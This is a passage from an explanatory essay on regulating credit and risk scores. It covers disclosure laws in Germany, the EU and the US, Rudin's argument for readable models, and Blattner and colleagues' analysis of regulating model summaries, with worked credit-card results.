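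The company that created the score must tell people, on request, which of their data and which criteria it used, how it weighted the most influential criteria, how informative the score is, and who received it. It must keep this information for a year. A lender that refuses a loan because of a credit bureau's report must also tell the applicant which database it consulted and which categories of data it considered.

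As under the old law, the company must be able to show, using a recognised statistical method, that the data are relevant to the prediction. Neither version sets a minimum for how much an input must add, and a feature that merely duplicates another is still relevant in the ordinary sense. The new law also lets consumer organisations go to court over breaches of § 37a, but an organisation that suspects a forbidden input would still need evidence that the score uses it.

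### The AI Act and American rules

The EU's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Developers must document how the system works and what data they used, and tell lenders how accurate it is. Authorities can inspect the documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. People can ask what role the system played in a decision about them. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

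American lenders must give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the refusal. The reasons must be factors the lender considered, but official guidance says listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A truthful notice can therefore name a few of the inputs the lender used and omit dozens of others.

American rules from 2024 require developers of certified health record software to say whether their prediction tools use certain fields, such as race, language and date of birth. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement.

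| Rule | List of inputs | Explanation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU court rulings | The person's data that the company used | Yes | A regulator or court sees disputed information |
| German § 37a | Data and criteria, on request | Weights of the main criteria | The company must be able to show relevance |
| EU AI Act | In documentation for authorities | The system's role in the decision | Authorities can inspect the system |
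| US refusal notices | Main reasons only | Main reasons only | None built in |
| US health software rule | Certain sensitive fields | Background on how the tool was developed | None built in |

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop RiskSLIM, argued in a widely cited 2019 article that companies should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones.

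Her argument starts from the fact that an explanation is a second, simpler model. If it matched the original everywhere, the company could use it instead. If it matches for 90 percent of people, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, who can't tell that their explanation is wrong. A point score doesn't have this problem, because the table the applicant reads is the formula that produced the score.

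She adds that the unreadable model often brings no benefit. With structured data and meaningful features, careful developers can usually find a readable model that performs about as well, partly because there tend to be many models with nearly equal performance. Vendors have little reason to look for one, since a secret formula is easier to sell than a table that anyone can copy.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an unreadable model if a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require a company that sells an unreadable model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

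The effect of Rudin's rule depends on how much more accurate the unreadable model is. In the bail study, two features did nearly as well as 64, and SCHUFA expected its readable score to be about as accurate as the old ones. But Franklin ranked Medicare patients by cost much better than the official linear formula, and the newest foundation models have widened the gap on public benchmarks. Where there is such a gap, the rule permits the unreadable model, and the auditor still has the same problem.

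The rule also needs a definition of "readable". Even a linear formula can be hard to read if its features overlap. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) report a regression for predicting credit card default that includes two flags about the same kind of card. The flag for a balance missing from the file has a weight of +9.50, and the flag for a missing credit limit has a weight of −9.49. Someone who saw only the first weight would think that a missing balance greatly raised the predicted risk, but the two weights almost cancel out when both values are missing.

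### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner and her co-authors reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Rudin. They ask what a regulator should do if a lender's model is too complex for the regulator to understand in full. The regulator can see only a summary, which is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables. It has two options:

1. **Require a simple model.** The lender may use only a linear formula with a few variables. The regulator understands all of it and can set every weight.
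2. **Regulate the summary.** The lender may use any model, but the weights in its summary must match the ones the regulator chooses. The lender decides everything that the summary doesn't capture.

The better option depends on what the lender and the regulator disagree about. Let $f(x)$ be the most accurate prediction for an applicant with file $x$, which is what the lender wants, and let $f^P(x)$ be the prediction that the regulator would prefer. Let $x_S$ be the few variables in the summary or the simple model. The regulator does better with the summary if

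$$\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f^P(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big]\;<\;\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f^P(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big]$$

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's preferred score that a simple model can't reproduce. So requiring a simple model is inefficient if the disagreement is easier to describe with a few variables than the regulator's preferred score is.

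Suppose the regulator's preferred risk estimates have a variance of 100, and a formula with two variables accounts for 70 of it. If the regulator requires that formula, it loses the other 30. If the lender's estimates differ from the regulator's with a variance of 20, and the summary captures 15 of that, regulating the summary loses only 5. But if the disagreement has a variance of 50, spread over hundreds of small features so that the summary captures only 10, the loss is 40 and the two-variable formula is better.

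In some cases the regulator doesn't need to restrict the model. If the regulator cares mostly about rural applicants and the lender about all applicants equally, both want an accurate prediction for each person, and a flexible model can satisfy both. A simple model would have to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for another. This assumes the lender has plenty of data on rural applicants, which Blattner and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

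They also apply the model to a regulator who dislikes differences between groups. Suppose the regulator deducts λ times the gap in average predicted repayment between majority and minority applicants. Its preferred prediction is then

$$f^P(x)=f(x)-\frac{\lambda}{2\bar g(1-\bar g)}\,\big(g(x)-\bar g\big)$$

where $g(x)$ is the chance that someone with file $x$ belongs to the majority, and $\bar g$ is the majority's share of applicants. With λ = 0.05 and a majority of 80 percent, an applicant whose file is equally likely to belong to a majority or a minority applicant gets 4.7 percentage points added to their predicted chance of repayment. Someone whose file is 95 percent likely to belong to a majority applicant loses 2.3 points.

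The most useful summary for this regulator therefore contains the variables that best predict group membership, even if they do little to predict repayment. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer. An agnostic explainer instead uses the variables that best describe the model's predictions in general.

### The test on American credit cards

Blattner and colleagues studied this with about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. Each file had 518 variables. They trained boosted trees on 80 percent of the files to predict whether the person would repay over the next two years, and tested them on the rest. The simple models were linear formulas with five variables, and the summaries also had five. They counted applicants as approved if their predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent.

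| Model | Approval gap, majority minus minority | Gap in average predicted repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unrestricted | 4.5 points | 10.1 points | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general summary regulated | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary regulated | about 0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

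Regulating either summary produced a smaller approval gap and better predictions than letting the lender choose a five-variable model. According to the paper's introduction, a simple model reduced the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but the paper's table shows reductions of 2.7 points under the lender's simple model and 3.5 under the regulator's. The word "by" seems to be a mistake for "to". The simple models therefore removed most of the gap, and their main weakness was inaccuracy.

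The summary works by changing particular weights. In the general summary, for example, the regulator reduced the weight on the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. For someone whose share was 10 percentage points higher, this lowered the predicted risk of default by 1.1 points. The targeted summary focused more on variables such as the average credit card limit, which reflect access to credit as well as past trouble with it.

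These results are weaker evidence against readable models than they appear, because the simple models used only five variables. A linear model with all 518 variables had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.867 for the boosted trees, which made only about 5 percent fewer ranking errors. Most of the accuracy lost by the five-variable models therefore came from using so few variables.

The five-variable model may not be a good example of its kind either. The lasso selected its variables. The same criterion was used to choose the five in the general summary, and two of those overlap heavily, since one records whether the file has no debt collections and the other whether it has no non-medical ones. A logistic regression on a single commercial credit score had a mean squared error of 0.1031, better than the 0.1103 of the lender's five-variable model. Blattner and colleagues found the same pattern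 with ten and twenty variables, but a better search, or fitting curves instead of straight lines, might have narrowed the gap.

Equalizing approval rates also made the predictions considerably less accurate. The targeted summary raised the mean squared error by 0.0097. If the unrestricted trees were close to the best possible predictions, the regulated model's predicted chance of repayment typically differed from theirs by about 10 percentage points (the square root of 0.0097). Its error was the same as the single commercial score's. It may still rank applicants better than that score, but its numbers are no longer plain estimates of risk. A regulator might accept this in exchange for equal approval rates, though applicants should probably know about it.

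The data have other limits. Everyone in the main sample had obtained a card, so the gap describes hypothetical approvals among people a lender had already accepted. The researchers also inferred minority status from names and addresses.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about a recession, while the lender gave bad times a weight of 20 percent. The test assumed that a group of 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times and all repay in good times.

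| Model | Squared error, good times | Squared error, bad times | Weighted as the lender would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unrestricted | 0.093 | 0.178 | 0.110 |
| Boosted trees, general summary regulated | 0.123 | 0.156 | 0.130 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary regulated | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.131 |
| Five variables, lender's choice | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.123 |

Blattner and colleagues conclude that complex models with a regulated summary are better for both sides. But on the measure of accuracy that their theory uses, the lender would prefer its own five-variable model to either regulated one (last column, calculated from their figures). The regulated models did make better approval decisions. With the general summary, for example, the lender would approve 55 percent of the people who default in good times, compared with 63 percent under the five-variable model.

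### What a summary can't guarantee

Regulating a summary of a score does not control which inputs the score uses. Suppose a lender's model lowers the scores of people who buy medicine, and these purchases are unrelated to the five variables in the summary. The five weights are the same whether or not the model uses the purchases. The regulator would have equalised approval rates but missed an input that the law forbids.

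The model also assumes that the summary is true. Researchers have shown that a company can build a scoring model that detects the artificial records used by explanation programs such as SHAP and LIME, and scores those without bias while discriminating against real people. A regression on the scores of real past applicants is harder to fool this way. But the regulator has to run the regression itself, using the model that made the decisions, so it needs version records and replayed decisions.

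A regulator that requires a readable score has to know which weights to demand. Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator knows as much about applicants and defaults as the lender does. A regulator without its own credit data would have to rely on the lender's figures to decide how to restrict the lender.

This model also leaves out the people being scored. It compares the interests of the regulator and the lender, and a simple rule is "inefficient" if it serves them badly. It doesn't count the benefit to an applicant who notices a wrongly recorded missed payment and gets it corrected. Rudin claims this as one of the main benefits of readable scores, so someone could accept the theorem and still prefer her rule.

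### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A regulator can require the developer of an unreadable model to show that the complexity achieves something before allowing it, rather than banning or accepting all such models. Rudin's weaker proposal is the mildest rule of this kind, because the company only has to report how well a readable alternative performs.

A developer could get around such a rule by submitting a poor alternative. For example, a lender could truthfully report that boosted trees easily beat a five-variable lasso model, even though a linear model with every variable nearly matched them. The regulator could prevent this by naming several methods the developer must try, such as FasterRisk and an explainable boosting machine, or by letting an independent team build the alternative from the same data.

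The rule also has to define equal performance. Suppose it allows an unreadable model only if that model raises the AUC by at least 0.01. In the credit card data, the boosted trees had an AUC 0.007 higher than the full linear model. The test set had about 60,000 people, of whom roughly 9,000 defaulted, so the margin of error is probably around 0.003. The gain is real but below the threshold, so the lender would have to use the linear model.

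With less data, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. A hospital might test two scores, one readable and one not, on 2,000 patients, of whom 100 have the outcome, and find an AUC of 0.86 for both. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the true difference could still be about 0.03 in either direction. The hospital uses the readable score if the developer must prove that the unreadable one is better, but can keep the unreadable one if the regulator must prove that the two are equally good. Finding no significant difference does not by itself show that the scores are equally good, and a developer who benefits from that result has a reason to keep the test small.

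A similar rule could apply to the number of features. Germany already requires companies to show that their data are relevant, and a regulator could also ask how much each addition improves accuracy. Testing the features one at a time would not work well. In the earlier example of overlapping features, a score with 20 features has an AUC of 0.765. Removing any one feature lowers the AUC by only 0.001, so every feature would look unnecessary, but removing fifteen lowers it to 0.722.

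The developer should therefore start with a short score and justify additions in groups, such as all the features from bank transactions or all those from shopping records. For each group, it would report:

- the change in AUC on new cases, with a margin of error,
- the change in the decisions that matter, such as losses at the lender's cut-off,
- the change for smaller groups, such as people with thin files or rare diseases,
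- the raw fields that the group adds to the list of inputs.

The last item shows what the applicant would have to check. A group of features that raises the AUC by 0.002 is probably not worth including in a loan score if it adds 40 fields, any of which could be wrong, but it might be if it adds only two.

The regulator can set a stricter standard where mistakes are harder to reverse. A court that wrongly keeps someone in jail causes more harm than a shop that wrongly refuses to let someone pay by invoice. The regulator could also demand more evidence from a company that won't let outsiders replay its decisions, because its claims about accuracy are harder to check too.

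A burden-of-proof rule can identify features that add no accuracy, but regulators still have to decide whether to allow one that improves it. Time at an address might well pass that test, but Germany has banned address data anyway. To enforce such a ban, the regulator needs to know only whether the data can enter the score, and a readable formula is one of several ways to find out.
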